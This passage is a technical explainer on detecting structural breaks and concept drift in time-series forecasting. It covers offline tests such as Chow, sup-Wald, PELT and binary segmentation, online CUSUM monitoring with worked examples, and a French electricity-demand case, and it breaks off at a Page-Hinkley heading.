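# Detecting structural breaks and retraining time-series forecasters

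## Structural breaks and what they do to a forecaster

Time-series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from its past values, often with the help of other variables. Grid operators forecast electricity demand, and shops forecast sales. Every method assumes that some pattern in past data will continue. A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the series, and it ends such a pattern. A model fitted before the break keeps producing forecasts suited to the old process.

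Economists were already concerned about structural breaks in 1941. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) quotes three who wrote in October of that year that the relations of 1935–39 might no longer exist at all. Machine-learning researchers later found the same problem in streams of sensor readings and news clicks, and named it concept drift.

### Forecasters, origins and errors

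A forecaster is a fitted model that predicts future values of a time series from past data. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write it as

ŷ(t+h) = g(Xₜ, θ),

where g is some function, Xₜ is everything known up to day t, and θ stands for the parameters, the numbers that fitting sets. Day t is the forecast origin, the last day with data. The horizon h is how far ahead the forecast looks.

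The training window, which econometricians call the estimation window, is the stretch of history used to fit θ. An expanding window starts at the first observation and grows as new ones arrive. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops its oldest observation whenever a new one arrives. A post-break window starts just after the latest break. Past data affect a forecast both through θ and through the recent values in Xₜ, so a forecaster that hasn't been refitted for a year may still use yesterday's value as an input.

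The error of a forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. The mean squared forecast error, or MSFE, averages the squared errors of n forecasts:

MSFE = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n.

Forecast errors of 3, −1 and 5 give a mean squared forecast error (MSFE) of (9 + 1 + 25) / 3, or about 11.7. The MSFE always equals the square of the bias, which is the average error, plus the variance of the errors around that average. Here the bias is 2.33, its square is 5.4, and the variance is 6.2. A structural break can change either part, and the remedies differ.

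### Which changes count as breaks

A series is stationary when its statistical properties do not depend on the date of observation. Hewamalage and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever in time the run starts. Many series are non-stationary without having a break. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, classes every series with a trend or a fixed season as non-stationary. A random walk, in which each value equals the last one plus fresh noise, is also non-stationary, and it can wander into what look like trends and sudden turns. A stationary series can also look non-stationary. Numbers of Canadian lynx furs rose and fell in strong cycles, as the animals outgrew their food supply and died back, yet the textbook classes the series as stationary because the cycles have no fixed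 length.

Non-stationarity is therefore too broad for this purpose. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats hotter summers and cooler winters as part of the process, and counts only an unforeseeable change in that process as drift. A forecaster with a seasonal term can account for the usual changes in July, but it has no term for the effect of a competitor opening next door.

Econometricians usually define breaks through a regression. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, use

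yₜ = xₜ′β + zₜ′δⱼ + uₜ,

where xₜ and zₜ are lists of predictors, uₜ is noise, and j numbers the regimes, the periods between breaks. With m breaks there are m + 1 regimes. The coefficients β hold throughout and the coefficients δⱼ change at each break, a case known as partial structural change. If every coefficient can change, the structural change is pure. The common kinds of break correspond to different parts of this equation:

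- In a level break the intercept changes, and the series moves up or down and stays there.
- In a trend break the coefficient on time changes, so that growth speeds up, slows or reverses.
- In a coefficient break the response to some other predictor changes, as when better insulation makes heating demand less sensitive to cold.
- In a variance break the spread of uₜ changes while the coefficients stay put.

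A break in variance alone can ruin forecasts. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes a predictor whose coefficient stays constant but whose forecasting power collapses because the outcome has become more variable. Refitting the coefficients would not help in that case, but the forecasts' stated uncertainty would need revision.

Changes also differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between its start and end points, so an abrupt change has width zero. Wider changes take two forms, which Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) illustrate in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*. In incremental drift, the data pass through many intermediate states, as when a sensor slowly wears out. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one slowly takes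 over, as when a reader becomes interested in holiday homes instead of houses but keeps returning to the old topic for a while. Many writers call both forms "gradual". Even an abrupt cause may produce a smooth change in the data because, as Castle and colleagues point out, a system with its own dynamics takes time to settle at a new level.

Recurring change needs separate treatment. *Continuous Evolution Pool* (2025) defines change as recurring if, across three successive dates, the process is in one state at the first, a different state at the second, and the original state again at the third. A forecaster that has discarded everything from the original state must then relearn it, so the usual advice to forget old data can backfire.

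Finally, an outlier is a single stray value after which the series continues as before, and Gama and colleagues argue that a forecaster should not adapt to it. An outlier differs from a break in how long it lasts, so someone has to choose a cutoff. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) cites a proposal that a new state must last more than one time step. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) lets the user set a maximum length and calls any shorter departure and return a "blip drift". On the first day after a jump, nobody can tell from the series alone whether it is an outlier, a blip drift or a break.

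### One subject, several vocabularies

Hewamalage and colleagues note that structural breaks overlap considerably with what machine-learning researchers call sudden concept drift. The overlap is incomplete, partly because machine learning starts from probability distributions instead of regression coefficients. Let X be the inputs and y the outcome. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, P(y given X) is the distribution of the outcome once the inputs are known, and P(X, y) is the joint distribution of X and y.

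| Term | Where it is common | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Structural break, structural change | Econometrics | A lasting change in the parameters of a process |
| Changepoint | Statistics | The date of a break, or an estimate of that date |
| Concept drift, broad sense | Data-stream research | Any change in P(X, y) over time |
| Real concept drift, concept shift | Machine learning | A change in P(y given X) |
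| Covariate shift | Machine learning | A change in P(X) while P(y given X) stays the same |
| Prior probability shift | Classification | A change in P(y) while P(X given y) stays the same |
| Dataset shift | Machine learning on fixed datasets | Any of these differences between training and test data |

Papers define concept drift differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses the broad sense, whereas *When to Retrain* (2026) reserves the term for changes in P(y given X). This narrow sense, a change in the relation that a model has learned, is closer to a level, trend or coefficient break. "Virtual drift" usually means roughly the same as covariate shift, though Gama and colleagues list several conflicting definitions.

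The distinction between a change in the inputs and a change in their relation to the outcome suits a spam filter better than a forecaster, because many forecasters use earlier values of the series they are forecasting as inputs. When the level of the series jumps, the outcome expected for given inputs changes at once, and the inputs change too within a few days. A change in the inputs can also make forecasts worse even if the relation stays the same. Hewamalage and colleagues show machine-learning models trained on a low range of values failing to follow a series that has risen above that range.

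### Why the errors share a sign

Suppose a forecaster contains a long-run mean θ₀ and the true mean shifts to θ₀*. Castle and colleagues show that the average forecast error becomes θ₀* − θ₀ and stays there until someone changes the estimate of θ₀. Noise scatters the individual errors around that average. The result holds even for a forecaster that matched the old process exactly.

Other parameter changes cause less systematic error. If the response to a predictor changes but the means of the series and the predictor stay the same, the forecast errors become more variable but still average zero. Omitting a relevant predictor also reduces accuracy, but if the data are stationary, the loss is already visible during fitting, so later forecasts perform about as well as users had reason to expect. Castle and colleagues conclude that shifts in the mean cause sudden failures in economic forecasts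 much more than badly specified models do.

Using recent values as inputs reduces the error that a break causes. An autoregression, for example, predicts a series from its own past values, as in ŷ(t+1) = μ + φ(yₜ − μ). If the mean rises by d and φ stays the same, the average input also rises by d, so the average forecast rises by φd, leaving an average error of (1 − φ)d. The errors stay biased in the same direction until μ is updated, because the model keeps pulling its forecasts back towards the old mean.

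Refitting is the obvious remedy for a break, and a small example shows how much it helps when the training window contains all of history. A daily series has a level of 100 for 80 days and then 100 + d for the 20 days up to today, plus independent noise with standard deviation 10. The forecaster predicts the plain average of its training window.

Let d be 5. A forecaster fitted on day 80 and left alone predicts about 100, with an average error of 5. Refitted today on all 100 days, it gives on average

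(80 × 100 + 20 × 105) / 100 = 101,

against a true level of 105. Since the new level accounts for only a fifth of the window, the refit recovers only a fifth of the shift. The MSFE for tomorrow is 100 from the noise, plus 1 from the sampling error of a 100-day average, plus 4² = 16 from the bias: 117 in all. Without the break it would have been 101.

The expanding window's average error shrinks slowly after the break and equals 80d / (80 + n) after n days. For d = 5, the error is still 2.5 after 80 days and reaches 1 only after 320. A post-break window would remove the bias at once, but its average would be noisier.

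The run of same-sign errors is also harder to see than the algebra suggests, so small shifts worsen forecasts for a long time before anyone can be sure of them. With normally distributed noise and d = 5, each error of the forecaster left alone since day 80 has only about a 69% chance of being positive, against 50% before the break. With d = 20, the chance is about 98%.

How much a break hurts a forecast depends on how the method uses past observations. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect using simulated monthly series of 144 observations. They made two otherwise identical copies of each series, one with a level shift of three standard deviations and one without, and forecast the last 18 months of both with three methods. Seasonal Naive repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. AutoETS is an automatic form of exponential smoothing, which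 in effect gives older observations less weight. NHITS is a neural network that here took the latest 18 observations as input. The table shows how much the shift raised the mean absolute scaled error, which is the average absolute error divided by that of a seasonal naive forecast on the training data.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal Naive | AutoETS | NHITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 months before the origin | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.005 |
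| 18 months before | 0.000 | 0.078 | 0.334 |
| 6 months before | 1.140 | 0.150 | 1.393 |
| 1 month before | 1.620 | 1.441 | 1.903 |
| *Error without any shift* | *1.012* | *0.807* | *0.716* |

One month after the shift, all three methods forecast poorly. By six months AutoETS has recovered almost entirely, while the other two are still mixing old and new values. The network's figure at 18 months is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.229. NHITS was the most accurate of the three without a shift, but one month after a shift its total error was about 2.62, against 2.25 for AutoETS. A ranking based on stable data may therefore not hold after a break. Sprangers and colleagues tested one large, clean shift in artificial data, using software they develop themselves. A shift of half a standard deviation, like d = 5 above, would give AutoETS far less to react to.

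### The steps of a pipeline

Gama and colleagues describe adaptive learning as a loop of predicting, comparing the prediction with the outcome when it arrives, and updating the model. In a working system, the loop has six steps, each of which can fail in a different way.

1. Monitor the forecast errors, the inputs or both. Outcomes may arrive late, and the record of errors then lags behind the series.
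2. Detect a break and estimate its changepoint. The alarm may come long after the break, a lag called the detection delay, or it may be a false alarm, raised when no break has occurred.
3. Choose the data for the new fit. Too long a training window keeps the old level in the average, and too short a one leaves the estimate at the mercy of noise.
4. Adapt the existing forecaster or refit it from scratch, as the retraining policy, the rule for when to refit, prescribes. A forecaster that adjusts after every observation can end up chasing outliers.
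5. Validate the new forecaster against the old one, usually by rolling-origin evaluation, which moves the forecast origin forward step by step and scores each forecast on data the model has not seen. Because test data from one step become training data in the next, careless code can leak future values into the fit.
6. Deploy the winner. The series may have changed again, or gone back to its old state, before the new forecaster makes its first live forecast.

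## Finding breaks in data already collected

An offline search looks for breaks in a stored series and can use every observation to date at once, whereas monitoring checks for breaks as data arrive. A forecaster needs the search to determine whether the series has broken and, if so, when the last break occurred, because a post-break training window starts at that date.

### Testing for one break

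Sometimes the analyst knows the candidate date beforehand, as with a change in tax law. The test that Gregory Chow proposed in 1960 then fits the same regression three times: to the whole series, to the part before the date and to the part after it. Let S, S₁ and S₂ be the three sums of squared residuals, k the number of coefficients and n the number of observations. The Chow statistic is

F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)].

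The numerator measures how much the split improves the fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator measures the noise that remains. If nothing has changed, and the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, F follows a standard distribution with published critical values.

In the running example (80 days at level 100, then 20 days at 100 + d, with noise of standard deviation 10), the level is the only coefficient. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10 × √(1/80 + 1/20) = 2.5. A shift of d = 5 is two standard errors, almost exactly the critical value at the 5% level, so the test detects the break only about half the time, even when given the right date.

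The date of a break is usually unknown. If an analyst picks the most suspicious point on a chart and applies the Chow test there, the ordinary critical value no longer holds, because the analyst has in effect taken the largest of many statistics. Casini and Perron recount that Quandt suggested in 1960 computing a likelihood ratio at every candidate date and using the maximum, and that Andrews gave the general theory in 1993. The common version, the sup-Wald test, takes the maximum of the Wald statistic, which compares the estimated change in the coefficients with its sampling error.

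A related statistic shows how much larger the critical value has to be. Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, define for each date k

CUSUM(k) = [sum of the first k values − (k/n) × sum of all n values] / (σ√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Without a break, this quantity wanders randomly and returns to zero at the end of the sample. On day 80 of 100 its standard deviation is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, so a test of that day alone would use a critical value of 1.96 × 0.4 = 0.78. But the largest absolute value over all dates exceeds 0.78 in about 57% of long series that contain no break. To hold false alarms at 5%, the critical value for the maximum must be 1.36. A shift of d = 5 moves CUSUM(80) by 0.8 on average, and the maximum then passes 1.36 only about a quarter of the time. Not knowing the date halves the chance of finding this break.

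Dividing CUSUM(k) by its standard deviation and squaring the result gives the Wald statistic for a change in level. That standard deviation shrinks towards zero at both ends of the sample, where the ratio becomes erratic. The sup-Wald test therefore skips a fraction of the dates at each end, which is called trimming. Casini and Perron report that tests without trimming usually perform poorly in samples of realistic size. With 15% trimming, a search over 100 days cannot place a break in the last 15 days, however large the shift.

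Casini and Perron also advise against a third version, the LM test, which estimates the noise as if no break had occurred. A large shift then counts as noise, so with d = 20 the estimated variance in the example rises from 100 to 164. In simulations with serially correlated errors, the test's power could fall towards zero as the shift grew.

### Several breaks at once

With m breaks, the least-squares method of Bai and Perron chooses the dates that minimise the sum of squared residuals over all m + 1 regimes, subject to a minimum length for each regime. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since five breaks fit into 100 days in about 71.5 million ways. Those combinations, however, all draw on the same 5,050 possible segments, and dynamic programming exploits this:

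1. Compute the sum of squared residuals for every admissible segment.
2. For every end day t, find the best single break in days 1 to t and store the result.
3. For two breaks, try each day s as the last break before t. Add the residuals of the segment from s + 1 to t to the stored one-break result for days 1 to s, and keep the smallest total.
4. Build the results for three breaks from those for two, and so on up to m.

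Casini and Perron note that estimating more than two breaks adds little computing time when every coefficient may change. If some coefficients must stay constant throughout, the procedure needs a few iterations.

Extra breaks never worsen the fit, so the residuals alone cannot determine the number of breaks, m. Bai and Perron's sequential test adds breaks one at a time for as long as each improves the fit by more than chance would. In their simulations, it estimated m better than information criteria did. But it can stop too early when a series shifts and later returns to its old level, because no single break describes that pattern well. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit (five is usually enough), and using the sequential test only if the first test rejects the hypothesis of no breaks.

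### Binary segmentation and PELT

Changepoint algorithms from statistics usually handle the number of breaks and their dates together, by minimising a penalised cost:

C(segment 1) + C(segment 2) + … + C(segment m + 1) + βm.

C measures how badly a constant model fits a segment, for example the sum of squared residuals divided by σ². The penalty β is added for each changepoint. One common choice comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Grantham and colleagues give as −2 log L + k log n, where L is the maximised likelihood and k the number of parameters. A changepoint in the level adds two parameters, a date and a new level, so for 100 days β = 2 log 100, or about 9.2. In the running example, a split after day 80 lowers the total of C by 16d²/100, leaving noise aside. That is 4 for d = 5 and 64 for d = 20, so the search will usually miss the small shift and accept the large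 one.

Binary segmentation minimises this cost approximately:

1. Find the one split of the whole series that lowers the cost most.
2. Accept it if the reduction exceeds β. Otherwise stop.
3. Repeat on each piece until no piece offers a large enough reduction.

The procedure is fast and roughly ranks the breaks by size as it goes, but each step looks for only one break. Suppose the level is 100, rises to 115 on days 41 to 60, and returns to 100. The best single split lowers the cost by only 6, which is less than the penalty of 9.2, so the algorithm stops with no changepoints. Two splits together would lower the cost by 36, well above their combined penalty of 18.4. Wild binary segmentation, a randomised variant, searches many random stretches of the series, some of which contain just one of the two shifts.

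PELT, short for Pruned Exact Linear Time, finds the true minimum. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced it in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011). It builds on an older recursion called optimal partitioning. Let F(v) be the lowest penalised cost for days 1 to v, with F(0) = −β. Then

F(v) = min over u < v of [F(u) + C(u+1, …, v) + β].

For each day v, the algorithm tries every earlier day u as the last changepoint, reuses the stored value F(u), and records the best u. After the last day, it traces the recorded choices backwards to recover all the changepoints.

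PELT shortens the list of days to try. As *A computationally efficient nonparametric approach for changepoint detection* (2016) states the rule, if on day v

F(u) + C(u+1, …, v) ≥ F(v),

then u can never again be the best last changepoint, and PELT deletes it. The reason is that cutting a segment in two never raises its cost C. Any later segmentation whose last changepoint is u would do at least as well with its last changepoint at v instead. *Efficient penalty search for multiple changepoint problems* (2014) gives a more general rule with an added constant K, which is zero when the cost is minus the log-likelihood.

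In the running example with d = 20 and no noise, a single segment has a cost of 7.8 on day 82, compared with 9.2 for a changepoint after day 80. On day 83 the single segment's cost rises to 11.6, so the changepoint is better. On day 85, F(0) + C(1, …, 85) is −9.2 + 18.8 = 9.6, which exceeds F(85) = 9.2. PELT therefore deletes u = 0 and no longer considers a series without a break.

The "linear time" in the name depends on the data. According to *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014), the running time never grows faster than n², where n is the length of the series. The expected running time is proportional to n under certain conditions, chiefly that the number of changepoints grows in proportion to n. Without changepoints, the rule deletes little. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley's *Supporting Material* (2012) includes simulations with exactly two changepoints, which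 it notes violate these conditions. A demand series with one break in ten years violates them too, but its 3,650 daily values make fewer than seven million segments, which a modern computer can process quickly. Speed becomes a concern with half-hourly data or thousands of series.

### Choices that decide the result

An exact algorithm removes one source of error, the search itself. The answer still depends on what the analyst asked it to minimise.

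The penalty matters most. With β = 4, the d = 5 shift would be borderline instead of hopeless, but noise alone would often be detected as a changepoint too. Since no single value suits every series, it helps to see how the detected changepoints vary with the penalty. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) describes an extension of PELT that solves the problem for a range of penalties. A changepoint that appears across most of the range is more credible than one that appears only at the lowest values.

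A longer minimum segment length makes the search less sensitive to outliers but prevents it from dating very recent breaks correctly. If segments can be as short as two days, the search can treat two unusual days as a separate regime. With a 30-day minimum, it cannot correctly date the break in the running example until ten days from now.

The cost function determines which kinds of change can be detected. Grantham and colleagues describe a pig's liver under observation for possible transplant. Its surface temperature varied strongly at first and much less after about ten hours, when the organ lost its viability. A cost based on the average could miss this change, but one with a separate variance for each segment would detect it. Ignoring a change in variance can also distort tests for changes in the coefficients, sometimes severely, according to Casini and Perron. The nonparametric version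 of PELT keeps the same recursion and pruning but assumes no particular distribution, which is useful when the kind of change is unknown. However, detecting a changepoint this way doesn't show whether the level, the spread or something else has changed.

### Spurious changepoints

The cost functions above model each segment as a constant plus independent noise. Real series rarely fit this model, so the search will add changepoints to account for whatever the model leaves out.

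If a series rises steadily by 0.2 a day for 100 days, the average of its second half is 10 above that of its first. With noise of standard deviation 10, a split in the middle lowers the cost by 25, far more than the penalty of 9.2. The search therefore reports a break in level even though the growth rate never changed, and on a longer record it would report a succession of upward steps.

Seasonality has a similar effect, because a cold season looks like a temporary regime. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) compares eight procedures on the electricity use of 370 clients between 2011 and 2014. When the procedures were set to detect a single change, one found none, some placed it in October 2012 and others in December 2012. The paper warns that the dates alone do not distinguish seasonal variation from a structural break. This warning seems well placed,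 because both months fall at the start of the cold season.

Autocorrelation, the dependence of each value on earlier ones, is harder to deal with. In a positively autocorrelated series, high values tend to follow high values, so a long run above the average can look like a shift in level. If each error equals φ times the previous one plus independent noise, the variance of a long average is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) times what it would be with independent errors of the same variance. For φ = 0.53 the factor is about 3.3. A CUSUM test that isn't adjusted for autocorrelation and uses the 5% critical value of 1.36 would report a break in roughly 62% of long series that have none.

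The value 0.53 comes from the global temperature record. Warming sped up around 1974, and Grantham and colleagues discuss claims that it has surged again since. A fit with a change of slope in 2015 gives warming of about 0.015 °C a year before and 0.021 °C a year after. Once the model includes autocorrelation, the apparent surge is no longer statistically significant, and it would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable. The record is still too short to tell whether warming has surged or kept a constant pace.

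A break can also look like autocorrelation. In the running example the noise is independent, but the shift of d = 20 alone gives the series an apparent day-to-day autocorrelation of nearly 0.4. An analyst who first fits an autoregression and then searches the residuals for breaks may therefore have already removed part of the shift. Grantham and colleagues prefer to fit trend, season, autocorrelation and changepoints together and compare the candidate models by BIC. In carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa, their method found changepoints that line up with volcanic eruptions and El Niño events.

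### Raw series or residuals: electricity demand in France

A simpler remedy is to model the known patterns first and search the residuals for breaks, though this leaves much to the analyst's judgement. In *Physics-informed machine learning*, Doumèche (2025) used this approach to date the drop in French electricity demand during the 2022 energy crisis, which followed high prices and the government's call to save energy. Raw demand was unsuitable because it varies with the weather, so Doumèche fitted a model of temperature and calendar effects to data from 2014 to 2017, then computed the gap between actual and expected demand from January 2018 to March 2023.

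Two features of this design kept the break visible. The model's training data ended years before the crisis, so the fit could not absorb any of the drop. Doumèche also left out recent demand as an input, although including it would have made the forecasts more accurate. Like the autoregression in the previous section, a model that uses yesterday's value partly follows a shift to a new level, so its residuals show only the rest of the shift, and it can be worse for finding breaks even when it forecasts better.

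The residuals were still autocorrelated, and their autocorrelation faded slowly, even in the quiet years 2018 and 2019. Doumèche concluded that looking for changepoints "in absolute terms" was pointless, because a more precise technique would keep finding more of them. Doumèche considered the series of about 70,000 values too long for an exact search and used binary segmentation instead. Doumèche then ranked the changes by size, compared them with the standard deviation of the residuals, and kept ten.

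The two largest breaks were the start of the energy-saving period, on 4 October 2022, and the first Covid-19 lockdown, on 15 March 2020. From October until the end of the data, demand averaged 10.6% below expectation, close to the 9% that the grid operator had estimated for that winter. This outside estimate supports the top of the ranking. The choice to list ten breaks is less well supported, and a forecaster's owner would have little reason to refit because of the ninth or tenth.

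The date is also less certain than it looks. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (Doumèche, Allioux and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, dates the same shift to 10 October. It also describes a transition between 5 September and 10 October, which suggests that households and firms cut their use over several weeks and that no single date is correct.

### How precisely a search can date a break

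The date of a break is uncertain even when the break is abrupt. If the levels before and after are known, a date j days from the true one fits better with probability Φ(−d√j / (2σ)), because the noise on those j days can offset enough of the shift. Here d is the size of the shift, σ is the standard deviation of the daily noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 10 and d = 5, a date one day off fits better than the true one 40% of the time, and a date 16 days off does so 16% of the time. With d = 20, the chance is 16% at one day and 2% at four.

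This formula does not include the length of the series. Ten more years of history would make the estimate of the old level more precise but would add no information about the days around the break. Casini and Perron state formally that, as the sample grows, the estimated position of a break as a fraction of the sample converges to the true value, but the estimated date does not.

Confidence intervals for the break date have drawbacks. Casini and Perron report that the standard intervals contain the true date less often than they should when breaks are small. Elliott and Müller's method has the most accurate coverage, but its intervals can span the whole sample, even for very large breaks, if the errors are serially correlated or the model uses past values of the series.

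Step-indicator saturation adds to a regression one variable for nearly every date, equal to 0 before that date and 1 from then on, and keeps only the few that matter. This creates about as many variables as observations, so the usual software tests them in blocks. *Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) instead estimates the probability of a break at each date. Its method assumes that the size of each step is either exactly zero or drawn from a distribution that gives little probability to values near zero.

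Neighbouring steps are almost identical: those starting on days 81 and 82 differ on a single day. The probability of one real break therefore tends to spread over several dates, none of which may reach one half. Konrad and colleagues propose reporting a window of w periods if the probability of at least one break inside it exceeds

[c₁ + κ(w − 1)] / (c₀ + c₁).

Here c₁ is the penalty for reporting a window that contains no break, c₀ the penalty for missing a break, and κ the penalty for each extra period of width. With the defaults of 1, 1 and 1/3, the threshold is 0.5 for a single date, 0.67 for two periods and 0.83 for three. Four periods would need a probability above 1, so three is the maximum. Suppose days 81, 82 and 83 have break probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.20, and no draw from the model contains more than one break in that stretch, so the probabilities can be added. No single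 day reaches its threshold, and the best pair totals only 0.65, but all three days total 0.85 and can be reported as a window.

Konrad and colleagues tested the method on simulated panels of ten series with 30 periods each. It matched the block-testing approach when breaks were rare and clearly outperformed it when they were frequent. In the panels with frequent breaks, more than half of its false detections were within one period of a real break for most break sizes, and a window can cover errors of this kind. The defaults suit their application, annual transport emissions, better than daily data, for which κ = 0.05 would limit the window to 20 days.

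### Breaks near the end of the sample

The latest break matters most to a forecaster but has the least data after it. The next table fixes the number of days before the break at 80 and varies the number after it. The middle column gives the standard error of the estimated shift when the break date is known. The last column gives the shift at which the improvement in fit equals the penalty of 9.2, ignoring noise.

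| Days since the break | Standard error of the shift | Shift that pays the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 4.8 |

A shift of d = 20 improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty after three days, while a shift of d = 5 takes 69 days. Even unlimited data from before the break would reduce the standard error after five days only from 4.6 to 4.5.

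Trimming and minimum segment lengths make breaks near the end of the sample even harder to find. If the true date lies in the excluded stretch at the end, the search either finds nothing or places the break too early, at the last date allowed. Removing these limits brings back the erratic statistics they prevent. Konrad and colleagues exclude the last observation from their candidate dates because a break there cannot be distinguished from an outlier.

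Dating a break too early or too late harms the next fit. Suppose d = 5 and the break happened 20 days ago. If the estimated date is 16 days too early, the post-break window includes 36 days, 16 of them at the old level, and its average is too low by 2.2. An estimate 16 days too late leaves only four days, whose average has a standard error of 5, as large as the shift.

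## Detecting a break as new data arrive

After each new observation, a sequential detector either raises an alarm or waits for more evidence. Waiting makes a false alarm less likely but adds to the detection delay.

A sequential detector needs a threshold designed for repeated testing, so rerunning an offline test every day doesn't work. *Monitoring procedure for parameter change in causal time series* (2012) recounts Chu and colleagues' point that repeated offline tests produce more false alarms than their stated level suggests. Suppose an analyst tests daily, at the 5% level, whether the average since monitoring began still equals 100. Without any break, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five days and 37% after 100 days, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

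### CUSUM

The sequential form of CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small deviations until together they become convincing. For an upward shift from a known level μ₀, the recursion is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + yₜ − μ₀ − a),

and the alarm sounds when Gₜ exceeds a threshold b. The allowance a is an amount subtracted every day, so that noise alone pulls the sum down. The floor at zero prevents a long quiet period from building up credit that a later break would have to use up first.

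In the running example, μ₀ is 100 and the noise has standard deviation 10. Take an allowance of 5, a threshold of 50 and a sum that starts at zero:

| Day | Value | Value − 100 − 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 112 | 7 | 10 |
| 3 | 115 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 104 | −1 | 19 |
| 5 | 118 | 13 | 32 |
| 6 | 121 | 16 | 48 |
| 7 | 109 | 4 | 52 |

The alarm comes on day 7, although no single value is extreme. Even 121 is only 2.1 standard deviations above 100. The last time the sum was zero, here just before day 1, estimates the changepoint. A second sum, with the signs reversed, detects downward shifts.

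*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that the best allowance, a, is half the shift, d, that one most wants to detect. For example, an allowance of 5 targets a shift of 10. For normal noise, the log-likelihood ratio between a shift of d and no shift is d(yₜ − μ₀ − d/2)/σ² for each value. With a = d/2, the recursion therefore adds up these ratios, apart from a constant factor.

### Delay against false alarms

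The usual measure of a sequential detector is its average run length, the average number of observations up to an alarm. This is the average time to a false alarm if there is no break, and the average detection delay if the break is present from the start. The software company SAS publishes average run lengths for many settings. The table converts some of them to the units of the running example, for a detector that runs the upward and downward sums at the same time.

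| Allowance | Threshold | No shift | d = 2.5 | d = 5 | d = 10 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80 | 368 | 84 | 29 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 40 | 168 | 74 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 50 | 465 | 139 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 1,277 | 249 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 25 | 358 | 191 | 68 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

With the setting used in the hand calculation, false alarms come every 465 days on average, or every 931 days with the upward sum alone. The waits vary widely, so the chance of at least one false alarm within a year is still 54%. For d = 5, the average detection delay is 38 days, and the chance of an alarm within the 20 days since the break is only about one in three.

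Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 makes false alarms 2.7 times rarer and delays the alarm for d = 10 by two days. The added delay is much longer for shifts smaller than the allowance. At d = 2.5 it is 110 days, because the sum still tends to fall after the break and only an unusual run of noise can push it over the threshold.

CUSUM's advantage over judging each day's value separately is largest for modest shifts. In JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a chart that signals whenever a single value lies more than three standard deviations from the mean gives a false alarm every 370 days on average. That chart takes an average of 155 days to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, while CUSUM takes 38. For a shift of three standard deviations, the simple chart is slightly faster, taking 2.0 days compared with 2.6 for CUSUM.

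These run lengths assume independent normal noise with a known mean and standard deviation. In practice the old level, μ₀, is an estimate. An average over 80 days has a standard error of 1.1, and an error of that size shortens the time between false alarms from 465 days to about 330.

The tabulated delays also assume that the sum is at zero when the break occurs. Starting the sum at half the threshold makes the detector faster in the first days. According to SigmaXL, a statistics package, this head start cuts the average delay for d = 10 from 10.38 days to 6.35, while the time to a false alarm falls only to 430 days. A head start makes sense right after a refit, when the new forecaster may already be wrong.

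The best setting depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed break would do. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy*, argue that common procedures limit false alarms so strictly that they often miss forecast breakdowns in small samples. Their procedure, developed at the Bank of England, takes into account the harm to policy from missing a break. A shop that can check an alarm in five minutes might accept a false one every few months.

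### Unknown shift sizes and autocorrelated noise

An allowance commits the user to a target size. The generalised likelihood ratio test avoids this by trying every size as well as every starting date. For a known old level, its statistic is the largest value, over all starting dates, of

(sum of deviations from μ₀ since that date)² / (number of days × σ²).

The seven deviations in the hand calculation total 87. A shift starting before day 1 gives 87²/(7 × 100) = 10.8, the largest value for any start within the week, and the estimated shift is 87/7 = 12.4. The number of possible starting dates grows every day, but the FOCuS algorithm deletes those that can never again give the largest value, much as PELT does offline. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average work per observation then grows only with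 the logarithm of the length of the series.

Fan and colleagues extend this test to autocorrelated data. Without the extension, autocorrelation causes more false alarms, or longer detection delays if the user raises the threshold to compensate. They "whiten" the series by subtracting from each value the part that earlier values predict. If each deviation equals φ times the previous one plus fresh noise, the whitened value is yₜ − φyₜ₋₁. A shift of d changes the first whitened value by the full d and every later one by only (1 − φ)d, and the test accounts for this pattern. They estimate the autocorrelation from a period without breaks and set the threshold by simulation, because the available formulas tend to make it too high.

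### Page-Hinkley

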